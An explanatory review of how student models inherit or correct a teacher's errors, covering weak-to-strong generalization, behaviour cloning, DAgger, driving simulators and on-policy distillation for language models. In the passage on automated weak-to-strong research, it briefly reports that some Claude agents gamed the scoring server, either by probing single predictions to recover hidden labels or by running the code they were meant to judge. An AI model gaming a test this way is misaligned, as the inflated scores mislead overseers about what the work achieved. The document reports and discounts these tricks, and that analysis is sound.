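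With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The student's agreement with the teacher fell, mostly on questions the teacher got wrong, and in a few of the most successful cases it dropped below the student's own accuracy.

The method also reinforces the student's own mistakes. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, Lang, Huang and Li's student scored 65.9 percent with plain training but 62.2 percent with the confidence loss, below its GPT-2 teacher's 64.9 percent. With a better teacher, the same loss raised the student's score from 80.9 to 82.5 percent. Their own method uses the student's own answer only where a classifier predicts that the student will be correct, and it reached 68.6 percent with GPT-2 as the teacher. The classifier has to be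 trained on correct answers to other questions.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues assess the teacher's labels instead. A small network uses the teacher's internal activity as it finishes an answer to predict whether the answer is correct. The student then trains only on the answers rated most likely to be correct. In the general-knowledge case above, this raised the student's score from 73.8 to 80.9 percent, which is 96 percent of the improvement from training on true labels. Selecting the answers in which the teacher was most confident gave 18 percent of that improvement. So the teacher's internal activity can reveal errors that its stated confidence does not. But the small network needs true answers from a related set of questions, and it works less well when the format of the task changes. It would probably miss a blind spot that none of those questions covered.

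### Methods found by Claude agents

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Anthropic gave the problem to AI agents. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was again to predict which chatbot reply people prefer. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and reached 0.97, which cost about $18,000. The agents could submit predictions to a server for scoring but had no access to the true labels.

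The published case studies cover five of the agents' methods, though not the one that scored 0.97. Four of the five use the student to decide how far to believe each of the teacher's labels:

- One searches the student's internal activity for a signal of which reply is better, and favours examples where that signal agrees with the teacher. It then adjusts the student until its preference reverses whenever the two replies swap places (PGR 0.93).
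- Another estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects its labels (0.78).
- A filter keeps the half of the examples whose labels fit best with the student's representation, for instance because similar examples have the same label (0.75).
- The last softens the labels of examples from which the student learns little during training (0.62).

The fifth method, which is simpler, trains first on the labels the teacher is most confident in, then on all of them (0.68).

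The label-correcting method works by Bayes' rule. It asks the untrained student for its opinion in several ways, and estimates the teacher's error rate from features such as the teacher's confidence and whether the two models agree. Suppose the student gives reply A an 80 percent chance of being better, and the teacher, which is right 70 percent of the time on such examples, prefers B. The probability that A is better is then

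0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

and the method changes the label to A. If the teacher were right 90 percent of the time, the result would be 0.31 and the label would stay B. After training on the corrected labels, the student has better opinions, and the method repeats the calculation with those.

These methods carried over only partly to other tasks. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code. The code score was about twice that of the best human-tuned method. The second method tested on these tasks reached 0.75 on mathematics but hurt performance on code. It relied heavily on the untrained student's answers, which were much weaker for code.

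The researchers also tried the label-correcting method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, but the score improved by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. (According to the summary, this was the agents' most effective method, but in the full report it is the one that scored 0.78.) The untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. In the example above, if the student gives A only a 55 percent chance, the probability comes to only 0.34, so the teacher's label is kept. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for the model's opinion too crudely, since they allowed it only a one-word choice without reasoning.

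The 0.97 figure is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit as often as they liked and select whatever happened to suit the test data. Some agents worked out true labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge. Anthropic says it disqualified the entries that used such tricks. The transfer to mathematics and code is better evidence that the best method has a real effect.

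A follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), found that training methods that agents developed on one model also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is some evidence that agents' methods may carry over to larger models, although these agents worked towards publicly available safety benchmarks rather than from a weak teacher's labels.

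### When the teacher follows a spurious cue

A teacher may rely on a spurious cue, as the classifier that told dogs from cats by colour did. Such a cue usually accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it. For example, a teacher can learn to tell cows from camels by whether the background is pasture or desert, and then mislabel the minority of photographs that break the pattern, such as one of a cow in a desert. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) study when a student improves on a teacher that has learned such a cue.

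The answer depends on three shares of minority examples: a in the teacher's labelled data, b in the student's unlabelled data and t in the test. In the simplest case, the student has plenty of data and represents backgrounds in a way unrelated to the teacher's. Apart from a common factor, the expected errors are then

teacher's error = p + (t − a)² · D

student's error = 1 + (b − a)² · D

Here D measures how sharply the teacher's features separate minority from majority examples, and p, which is at least 2, grows with the number of background features that the teacher uses. With p = 2, D = 20 and a balanced test (t = 0.5), the formulas give:

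| Minority share, teacher's data | Minority share, student's data | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

The student always improves when the two shares match, but it can get worse when they differ. The last two rows are surprising because balancing the student's data removes most of the improvement if the teacher's data were skewed. A fitted model is most accurate near the average of its training data. A student that ignores the background learns the average of the teacher's answers over the student's pictures, and that average is most reliable when those pictures have the same mix as the teacher's.

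In experiments with five pretrained image networks and four sets of photographs, students whose teacher was trained on balanced data gained more as the share of minority pictures in their own data rose. When the teacher was trained on the original, skewed data, students gained most if their own data had the same skew, and gained less as those data became more balanced.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues train the student a second time, using only the examples on which it was most confident after the first round. The second round also uses a loss that limits the penalty for disagreeing with any one label, so a few wrong labels do less damage. The method doesn't require knowing which pictures belong to the minority. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons, with mean relative gains ranging from 4.3 percent on photographs of faces to 11.7 percent on ImageNet-9, a dataset of objects against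 varied backgrounds. On a dataset of bird pictures, accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose by 21 percent. When the teacher's data are skewed and the student's are balanced, selecting confident examples helps partly because it discards minority pictures, which brings the student's mix closer to the teacher's.

The theory covers a teacher that could represent the truth but had too few examples to learn it well. It does not cover a teacher that follows a fixed rule, such as a braking controller that ignores every stopped vehicle. The student's confidence may not help with such a teacher either, because a student that has learned the rule will be confident in it.

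### Teachers, students and judges that share errors

A teacher's accuracy says little about whether its errors are the same as the student's. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this with a score that corrects for chance agreement. Error consistency, the older measure, only records whether both models are right or both wrong, so two models that always choose different wrong answers count as identical. Goel's score compares the probabilities that the models give to each answer:

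similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the models would give the same answer if each sampled one from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the same quantity for two independent models of equal accuracy. If both give the right answer a probability of 0.7 on average and each question has three wrong options, chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.64 then gives a similarity of (0.64 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.25.

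The team compared 12 pairs of teachers and students on 15 of the language tasks from Burns's study. Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their teacher before training (a correlation of −0.85). Much of this correlation reflected the gap in accuracy between the two models, but a correlation of −0.35 remained after controlling for that gap.

Goel and colleagues also divided the test questions according to whether the teacher and the ceiling model were right. Where the teacher was wrong and the ceiling model right, the student was right 71.9 percent of the time. Since these were yes-or-no tasks, it repeated the teacher's error on the other 28.1 percent, although the same network avoided those errors when trained on ground truth. Where the teacher was right and the ceiling model wrong, the student was right 42.2 percent of the time. The paper attributes this entirely to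 knowledge the student gained from the teacher, which goes too far because two training runs of the same network also differ on some questions by chance. Still, students could do better than the ceiling model if they learned everything their teachers knew that they did not.

Similarity between models also distorts evaluation. Developers often use one language model to mark another's answers, and Goel's team had nine models judge answers to difficult questions without seeing the solutions. Even after allowing for accuracy, all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with correlations between similarity and marks of 0.35 to 0.65. One Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51 against 41 percent). A judge from a different company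 may therefore still share the student's errors and mark them as correct.

Such judges may be getting harder to find. Among 130 language models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when the comparison included only models from different developers. Differences in question difficulty explained little of the trend. These results are correlations, and testing the cause would require a way to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

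### Whether human errors are easier to copy

Burns and colleagues warn that their experiments may make the problem look easier than it is, because a weak model's errors may be harder for a student to copy than human errors. Large language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so a future model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including where they are wrong. If it trains on human labels, the easiest thing for it to learn may be to answer as a person would. Pretraining has done far less to teach today's students how a small language model errs.

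There is some contrary evidence. Larger students agreed with their teachers' errors less often than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to copy them. If this trend continued, stronger models would be safer students. But the trend comes from errors that students had not already learned to predict, which is what the objection is about.

A more direct test is to make the errors easy to copy. Burns's team built teachers that used only some of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce their answers exactly. These students hardly improved on their teachers. When the team instead flipped true labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the teachers' answers, the students were far more accurate than the labels, as Li and Cai's formulas would predict.

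In the most extreme version, the team added the teacher's verdict to every question and asked what the student thought, so copying the teacher required no skill. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, although the confidence loss still helped on several tasks.

Human labels probably lie between these cases. A student model trained on many people's labels should average out their individual mistakes, as the chess networks did. But misconceptions that many people share also recur in the text the model learned from, and it could copy those errors most easily. Burns and colleagues suggested testing this by having eight- or nine-year-old children label the training data for the strongest available models and seeing whether the results resemble those with weak models as teachers.

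## Imitation in control tasks and what DAgger corrects

In most of the tasks so far, a student's wrong answer did not affect its next input. In control tasks such as driving, it always does, because a car that steers slightly too far to the left has a different view of the road a moment later. A student can therefore get into situations that its teacher never met and for which the teacher's recordings contain no correct action. Failures in those situations are new errors, not ones inherited from the teacher. DAgger removes many of them by having the teacher label situations that the student gets into, but the student still inherits the teacher's mistakes in those labels.

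### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to train a controller from recordings is behaviour cloning. The student learns to predict the teacher's action from the current input, treating each moment as a separate example. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes an early success, the ALVINN project of 1988. Its network, which had an input of 30 by 32 pixels and a single hidden layer of five units, drove a vehicle across North America.

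The method's weakness shows after the first small mistake. Suppose the braking controller never lets the gap to a moving car ahead fall below 40 metres. A network cloned from its logs brakes a little late, and the gap shrinks to 35 metres. The logs contain no gap that short, so the network's next command is partly extrapolation. If that command brakes too weakly, the gap shrinks to 25 metres, which is even further from the logged gaps.

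Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *RoG-DAgger*. They studied SimLingo, a network that learned from a rule-based driver to drive a simulated car using camera images. Near-collisions were common when SimLingo drove but rare in its training data. Collisions accounted for about 80 percent of its failed routes.

### What one mistake can cost

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how badly a cloned student can do:

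J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

- T is the number of decisions in one run.
- J(π) is the expected total cost of a run in which the student, π, makes the decisions. Each decision costs between 0 and 1.
- J(π*) is the same total for the teacher, π*.
- ε is the student's rate of disagreement with the teacher, measured in the situations that the teacher's own actions lead to.

The T² arises because the student has T chances to make a first mistake, with an average probability of at most ε per step, and one mistake can spoil up to T decisions. For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the extra cost can be as high as 100² × 0.01 = 100, the cost of failing at every step. In a less extreme case, a student that has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake at each step and never recovers would spend 37 of the 100 steps off course on average, compared with 1 if its mistakes had no later effects.

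A better limit applies when the student's error rate is low in the situations that it gets into itself:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here ε is the rate of disagreement in the student's own situations, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher makes all the later decisions. The formula comes from considering runs in which the student makes the first few decisions and the teacher makes the rest. Giving the student one more decision changes the expected cost only if the two disagree about it. They disagree with probability ε on average, and a disagreement adds at most u. Moving from a run controlled by the teacher to one controlled by the student takes T such changes, so the total increase is at most uTε.

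For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the product uTε is simply u:

| | Greatest extra cost |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 100 |
| Low error in the student's own situations, u = 1 | 1 |
| The same, u = 5 | 5 |
| The same, u = 100 | 100 |

If the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the improvement is large. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, as when a car goes over a cliff, u is as large as T and the second limit is no better than the first. The two values of ε may also differ, because it is usually harder for a student to match its teacher in unusual situations.

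### When cloning does better or worse than T²

The T² limit is a worst case, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning can often avoid it. Let δ be the probability that the student departs from the teacher during a run. A run without a departure has the same cost as the teacher's, so the extra cost is at most Tδ. In the worst case δ is as large as Tε, which gives T²ε. But longer recordings also make it easier to rule out a student that disagrees with its teacher. Foster and colleagues prove that if the teacher always takes the same action in a given situation, δ need not grow with the length of the run. The extra cost then grows in proportion to T, as it does for DAgger when mistakes are easy to repair.

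Their proof requires training with the logarithmic loss (cross-entropy), using one set of weights for all time steps, and having a student that can represent the teacher exactly. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the share of the reward that students lost did not grow as runs became longer.

Students often cannot represent their teachers. When teachers had information that the students lacked, *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that losses depended strongly on the length of the run with cloning, and less strongly with DAgger. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) tested two kinds of student on 100 randomly generated grid worlds. DAgger did better than cloning when the student was a linear classifier too simple to represent the teacher. When the student was a deep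 decision tree, which could represent the teacher, both methods reached the teacher's performance at the same rate.

Cloning errors can also grow faster than T². A steering angle can take any value, so a student almost never matches the teacher's exactly. By the definition above, ε is then close to 1 and neither limit is useful. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that small differences in such actions can grow as fast as 2 to the power T, even in a smooth environment without randomness. If the student predicts k actions at a time, and predicts the whole sequence well, the growth falls to roughly (k + 1) to the power T/k. For T = 10 and k = 5, that is a factor of 36 instead of 1,024.

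### DAgger step by step

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects the missing examples by putting the student in control:

1. The teacher performs the task, and engineers train a first student on the recordings.
2. The student performs the task, usually in a simulator, while the engineers record every situation it gets into.
3. The teacher provides the action it would have taken in each of these situations.
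4. The engineers add these pairs to all the earlier data and train a new student on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the student that does best on validation data.

The teacher can also make some of the decisions during step 2, less often in each round. This helps because the first students perform so badly that they spend time in situations later students will never reach.

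Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one student's cost exceeds the teacher's by no more than uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the lowest average error that any single student could achieve on all the situations collected. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, an assumption deep networks do not satisfy.

"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" tests DAgger on two games and a reading task. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a linear controller steered a kart around a track floating in space, using a shrunken image of the screen. A person supplied the correct steering. When the controller was trained only on recordings of the person's driving, extra laps did not help, because they were nearly all alike and showed no recoveries. With DAgger, which added one lap of about 1,000 examples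 per round, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. SMILe, an earlier method that also trained the controller on situations it reached itself, still produced about two falls per lap after 20 rounds.

In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so its recordings never showed Mario standing right against one. The cloned student often got stuck there, and additional recordings did not help. DAgger's early students also got stuck, but the planner then showed which buttons to press in that position, and later students freed themselves. They averaged a distance of 2,980 on stages about 4,250 long. This rose to 3,030 when the planner made some of the decisions in early rounds, perhaps because less of the data then showed Mario stuck in the same place.

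The reading task was to recognise handwritten words letter by letter, with the previous prediction as an additional input. A classifier that ignored the previous letter got 82 percent of letters right. Training with the correct previous letter as an input raised this to 83.6 percent, and DAgger raised it to 85.5 percent. The labels were the true letters, so the student had no teacher's mistakes to inherit, and DAgger's 1.9-point gain came entirely from removing errors the student had introduced itself.

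### The teacher's own errors remain

Both limits start from J(π*), the teacher's own cost. DAgger makes the term added to it smaller and leaves J(π*) as it is.

Suppose the braking controller makes 100 decisions per trip, and each decision made while the car is dangerously close to something has a cost of 1. Suppose also that the controller's average cost is 4 per trip, all of it due to stopped vehicles, and that u = 5.

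| | Controller's own cost | Most the network can add | Limit on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned network, ε = 0.01 | 4 | 100 | 100 (the maximum possible) |
| DAgger, ε = 0.01 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| DAgger, ε = 0.001 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Exact copy, ε = 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The additional errors come from scenes such as the shrinking gap. When the network lets the gap fall to 25 metres in the simulator, the controller labels that moment "brake hard", and the next network learns to recover. The controller's labels are good here even though its logs contain no such scene, because its rule works for any gap to a moving car.

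The controller labels each approach to a parked truck "do not brake", and every round of DAgger adds more examples with this label. The network may even get worse. Suppose the first network happened to brake for some parked trucks because they looked like slow-moving ones. This corrected the controller's error, but DAgger treats the braking as a disagreement with the controller and trains the next network not to do it.

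The formulas give only upper limits, so a student can still do better than its teacher, for example by averaging out the teacher's random errors. But DAgger doesn't train the student to do this, because it records what the teacher would have done and not what happened next. As ε approaches zero, the student's cost approaches the controller's 4, which includes every failure to stop for a truck. A student trained on the consequences of its actions can learn that braking for the truck was right.

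### Advice that does not prevent the crash

DAgger also puts the teacher in situations its own driving avoids, and it may choose poor actions there. PDM-Lite, the rule-based driver that taught SimLingo, shows how this can happen. It runs in CARLA, a driving simulator, with exact data about the road and every vehicle, and has a nearly perfect score on Bench2Drive, a benchmark of short routes. PDM-Lite follows a route calculated in advance. When it predicts a collision with another road user, it mainly responds by setting its target speed to zero, without checking that braking will prevent the collision.

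PDM-Lite avoids collisions by braking on its planned path, which is nearly always enough on its own drives. But a student may reach a junction too fast to stop, where only a swerve would avoid the other car, and PDM-Lite's label is still to brake. Zhong and colleagues collected moments shortly before a student's collision and simulated what would happen if the car followed PDM-Lite's labels. In a noticeable share of cases, it would still have crashed.

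A student that learns this advice inherits an error that barely shows in the teacher's own score. The error appears in the formula as a large u, because the teacher cannot repair the student's mistake.

Zhong and colleagues' method, RoG-DAgger, gives the teacher more options. When PDM-Lite would brake for a predicted collision, the method also tries paths shifted sideways by increasing distances and, at junctions, a quarter and half of the current speed. It simulates each combination and keeps those that avoid the collision without leaving the permitted lanes. It also adjusts when the teacher takes over from the student and limits the teacher's field of view to the student's. Together, these changes raised SimLingo's driving score from 22 to 45 out of 100 on Longest6 v2, a benchmark of longer routes. On a test with unfamiliar situations, its success rate rose from 55 to 63 percent.

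Correct advice can also do harm if the student can't use it. In a simulation by Laskey and colleagues, a student steered a simple robot that was four times heavier in one region than in the other to a target. The teacher used a different linear rule in each region, but the student could learn only one linear rule. The teacher's demonstrations stayed in the light region, and a student cloned from them matched the teacher. DAgger's early students strayed into the heavy region, so later ones had to fit both rules at once and never matched the teacher.

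In *How to Guide Your Learner*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that DAgger had no advantage over cloning in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and suggested that mistakes there are too hard to recover from. DAgger did better than cloning in a set of six Atari games, where most mistakes are probably easier to recover from.

### Human teachers

DAgger is harder for people than for programs, because a person has to say what the right action would have been without carrying it out and seeing the effect. Laskey and colleagues tested this with ten students, who taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then continued training in two separate ways. In one, they gave 40 more demonstrations. In the other, they watched 40 of the robot's attempts on video at half speed and used a mouse to mark what it should have done.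 Robots trained on demonstrations alone succeeded about 60 percent of the time, and those trained with DAgger about 40 percent.

Five of the participants later tried to reproduce their own demonstrations using the mouse. The correlation between the two sets of actions was 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it. The participants had therefore taught the robot something different from what they did themselves.

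Random mistakes alone would not necessarily cause lasting harm. In the grid worlds, the researchers replaced about 30 percent of the teacher's labels with random ones, and both cloning and DAgger still reached the teacher's performance with enough data. Sixty attempts may have been too few for the participants' mistakes to average out, or their mistakes may have been systematic. DAgger's data were also harder to learn from, because the robot's failed attempts called for complicated recoveries. The study does not separate these causes.

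HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger, avoids the problem of labelling after the fact by letting the person decide when to take control. But when Liu, Xu and colleagues used a person instead of a trained program as the teacher in MetaDrive, HG-DAgger was only slightly better than cloning, whose performance had fallen by 75 percent. That result depends on a single person's driving. The researchers blame the unreliable timing of human interventions, and they got better results with a rule that called in the teacher only when the student's action was likely to have bad consequences.

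### Teachers that see more than the student

A teacher can be right every time and still produce a dangerous student, if it has information that the student lacks. Let o be the student's observation, a the student's action and A the teacher's action. A can vary among situations that look identical to the student, so let m be its average over all situations with observation o. The student's expected squared error is then

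E[(a − A)² | o] = (a − m)² + E[(A − m)² | o]

We can write a − A as (a − m) + (m − A), where m is the average of the teacher's action A given what the student can observe. When we square this and take the average, the cross term disappears because m − A averages to zero. Only (a − m)² depends on the student's action a, so the best choice is a = m. The remaining term, (m − A)², is error that training can't remove.

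The same averaging removed random label errors in the photographs of blocked lanes, but here it can be unsafe even though every label is correct. Suppose 5 percent of parked vans hide a pedestrian who is about to step out. The teacher can read the simulator's list of pedestrians, so it brakes at 8 m/s² in those cases and drives on in the others. A student with only a camera gets the same picture in both cases and learns to brake at the average, 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 m/s², which hardly slows the car. A careful driver without the list would slow down for every parked van, but the teacher never demonstrates this because the list makes it unnecessary.

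Averaging actions can also produce an action the teacher would never take. Suppose debris blocks the lane and only the teacher knows which neighbouring lane is free. The teacher may swerve two metres left half the time and two metres right the other half. The student averages these to zero and drives straight into the debris.

In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove the corresponding result for cross-entropy, which is that the student learns the average of the teacher's probabilities. With this loss, the student would brake hard for a random 5 percent of vans, or for none if it always took the most probable action.

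The paper's example has four doors. One gives 1 point but needs a code that takes time to discover. Of the other three, one gives 2 points and two take away 2 points each, and their positions change at random. A teacher that knows the positions always opens the door that gives 2 points. A student that copies the teacher without knowing the positions opens one of these three doors at random and loses two thirds of a point on average. The student's best strategy is to find the code and get 1 point, but the teacher never demonstrates this. The teacher makes no mistakes in this example, so the student's losses all come from new errors.

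DAgger does not solve this problem in general. Weihs's result holds for any mix of situations, so collecting new ones only changes the weights in the average that the student learns. DAgger can help if the student can succeed without departing from the teacher's behaviour, for example because the missing information soon becomes visible.

Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of unequal information from the difficulty of the task in *IGDrivSim*. Their students had to find a goal in a maze. Cloning worked when teacher and student could both see the whole maze. It also worked when both could see only their immediate surroundings, so a limited view alone did not make it fail. Cloning failed when the teacher could see the goal and the student could not, because the teacher walked straight to the goal and never demonstrated how to search for it.

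Grislain and colleagues also cloned human drivers from recorded traffic, then added a penalty for collisions and for leaving the road. When the student could see only 4 metres, the penalty reduced the share of runs in which it left the road from 7.2 to 4.3 percent. When it had a full view of the recorded scene, the share fell from 7.8 to 6.7 percent. They point out that even with the full view, the student lacks information that human drivers use, such as the sound of horns. But a penalty for bad driving might help any student.

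### LEAD: a teacher limited to the student's view

Engineers can also change the teacher. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) trains teacher and student together and penalises the teacher for actions that the student cannot imitate. This requires a teacher that can learn. For their study *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) rewrote PDM-Lite, a rule-based teacher.

PDM-Lite had two advantages over a student with cameras and lidar. It could react to road users that no sensor on the car would detect, and it had the exact speed and acceleration of every vehicle, so it could pass others safely with very small margins. A student that copies those margins without the exact measurements will sometimes crash. The new teacher, also called LEAD, differs in these ways:

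- It ignores road users outside the student's camera view, taking account of weather and time of day, and stops only for traffic lights that the camera can see.
- It drives no faster than the surrounding traffic, because the student often cannot see a speed limit sign.
- It brakes for hazards nearby even when it does not predict a collision.
- It slows down at night and in heavy rain.
- When it turns across oncoming traffic, it treats the other vehicles as larger than they are.

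Nguyen and colleagues trained the same network, TransFuser++, on equal amounts of driving by each teacher. They repeated the training three times and tested the students on Longest6 v2 (36 routes of about 2 km) and Bench2Drive (220 routes of about 150 metres). The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every infraction.

| Driving score | PDM-Lite as teacher | LEAD as teacher |
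|---|---|---|
| Teacher, Longest6 v2 | 73 | 73 |
| Student, Longest6 v2 | 22.5 | 34.1 |
| Teacher, Bench2Drive | 97.0 | 96.8 |
| Student, Bench2Drive | 83.6 | 84.9 |

The student improved by 11.5 points on the long routes, although its teacher's score did not change. The original student would have scored about 73 if it had only inherited PDM-Lite's errors, so most of its failures must have been new errors. Changing what the teacher could react to removed some of them. The gain was much smaller on the short routes, where a student has less time to make mistakes.

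Although the two teachers score equally, they drive differently. On Longest6 v2, PDM-Lite completed 100 percent of the route distance and LEAD 93 percent, so LEAD must have committed fewer infractions to match its score. On Bench2Drive, LEAD finished 96.6 percent of routes without an infraction, compared with 92.3 percent for PDM-Lite. Some of the student's gain may therefore come from copying a more cautious driver, which could help even a student with perfect sensors. Training a student on a teacher with LEAD's caution and PDM-Lite's full information would show how much of the gain comes from caution.

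### Steering at the target point

The student trained by LEAD still made a mistake that neither teacher made. The student navigated by one target point at a time, a position ahead on the route, while the teacher had the whole route in detail. When the point lay in a neighbouring lane, the student steered sharply towards it regardless of traffic, and it did the same when the point was inside an obstacle.

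The student could learn this habit from flawless driving. In the recordings, the teacher is always on its route and its path always leads to the target point, so steering toward the point is an easy way to predict the teacher's action. The point is a spurious cue, like the pasture behind the cows. The habit also helps by pulling the car back after it drifts off the route, a situation the recordings never show.

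Earlier researchers had blamed the bias on the student's poor understanding of the scene, but Nguyen and colleagues found that it persisted when they improved that understanding. They identified two other causes. The network received the target point only at a late stage, in a small component that had little information about the surroundings, and a single point does not specify a manoeuvre such as a lane change. Removing the component and supplying the point together with the sensor data raised the score on Longest6 v2 from 34.1 to 40.7. Giving the student the previous, current and next points raised it to 42.1, although this gain is within the variation between training runs. The car also strayed from its route more often, since it no longer steered abruptly back towards the target.

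With more training data, radar and a larger image network, the best student scored 62 on Longest6 v2, 11 points below its teacher. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the gap largely to compounding errors and suggest DAgger as a remedy. The gap was far wider in a town absent from the training data, where routes averaged 12 km and the student's driving score was 3.5, compared with 36.3 for PDM-Lite.

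## On-policy distillation in language models

A language model has the same problem as a driving system trained by imitation, because each word it generates becomes part of its next input. On-policy distillation uses DAgger's solution, in which the teacher evaluates the student's own output. Whether the student learns the teacher's errors depends largely on one detail of the loss.

### How the teacher scores the student's text

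Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a probability for every possible next token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a research post from an AI company, describes the procedure:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt, drawing each token at random from its own probabilities.
2. The teacher processes the same answer and computes the probability it would have given each token at that point.
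3. Each token receives the score log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The updated student then writes new answers.

The post illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated it as arithmetic and didn't account for the ice melting. The teacher's scores were low for the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not for the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the text before it. A good score therefore means the teacher would probably have continued the same way, but the continuation may still be wrong.

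On-policy distillation spread because it takes less compute than reinforcement learning, the main alternative. Reinforcement learning typically gives one reward for a whole answer, while in distillation the teacher scores every token. According to figures from the Qwen3 developers, quoted by Thinking Machines Lab, reinforcement learning raised a student's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 55.0 to 67.6 percent in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent in 1,800. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers use the method in post-training, the stage after general training on text. The method can also merge models. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) cites KAT-Coder-V2, which combines five specialised coding models.

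DAgger's teacher supplies its own action even if the student would never have tried it, but in the procedure above, the teacher only scores tokens the student generated.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and its value depends on their order. Let q(v) be the teacher's probability for token v and p(v) the student's probability at the same point in the text. Then

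forward KL = Σ q(v) · log(q(v)/p(v))

reverse KL = Σ p(v) · log(p(v)/q(v))

where Σ adds up the values for all tokens. Forward KL is large when the student neglects a token that the teacher often chooses. Reverse KL is large when the student often chooses a token that the teacher considers unlikely.

Ordinary distillation uses forward KL for its teacher term, while the token scores above correspond to reverse KL. But Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) stress in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* that engineers can use either direction with text from either the teacher or the student. Forward KL on the student's text is close to DAgger.

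Suppose that only two tokens are possible, an error and the correct one, and let p and q now be the two models' probabilities for the error. The student computes a score for each token, and the difference between the scores is the log-odds of the error, logit p = log(p/(1 − p)). The slope of the loss with respect to this difference is p − q for forward KL and p(1 − p)(logit p − logit q) for reverse KL. A training step with learning rate η moves the two scores by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the log-odds change by

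forward KL: 2η(q − p)

reverse KL: 2ηp(1 − p)(logit q − logit p)

The extra factor p in the second formula reflects the fact that the student has to choose a token before the teacher can score it. Its effect is large when p is small:

| | Only the teacher often errs | Only the student often errs |
|---|---|---|
| Student's probability of the error, p | 0.0007 | 0.2 |
| Teacher's probability of the error, q | 0.2 | 0.0007 |
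| Forward KL | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| Reverse KL | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| Change in log-odds under forward KL | +0.4η | −0.4η |
| Change in log-odds under reverse KL | +0.008η | −1.9η |

The formulas predict that reverse KL removes the student's own error almost five times as fast as forward KL but passes on the teacher's error about fifty times more slowly. The change under either loss reaches zero only when p = q, so with enough training the student should copy the teacher's error completely in both cases.

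### Teachers that close a list too early

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ErrOPD* with an error whose frequency they controlled. Their models had to score eight items, such as products from a shopping search, and return a list with one entry per item. The researchers trained the teachers on data in which about a fifth of the lists ended after the seventh item. The teachers then ended the list early in 19 to 22 percent of their samples, but the students did so in at most one of 808 samples.

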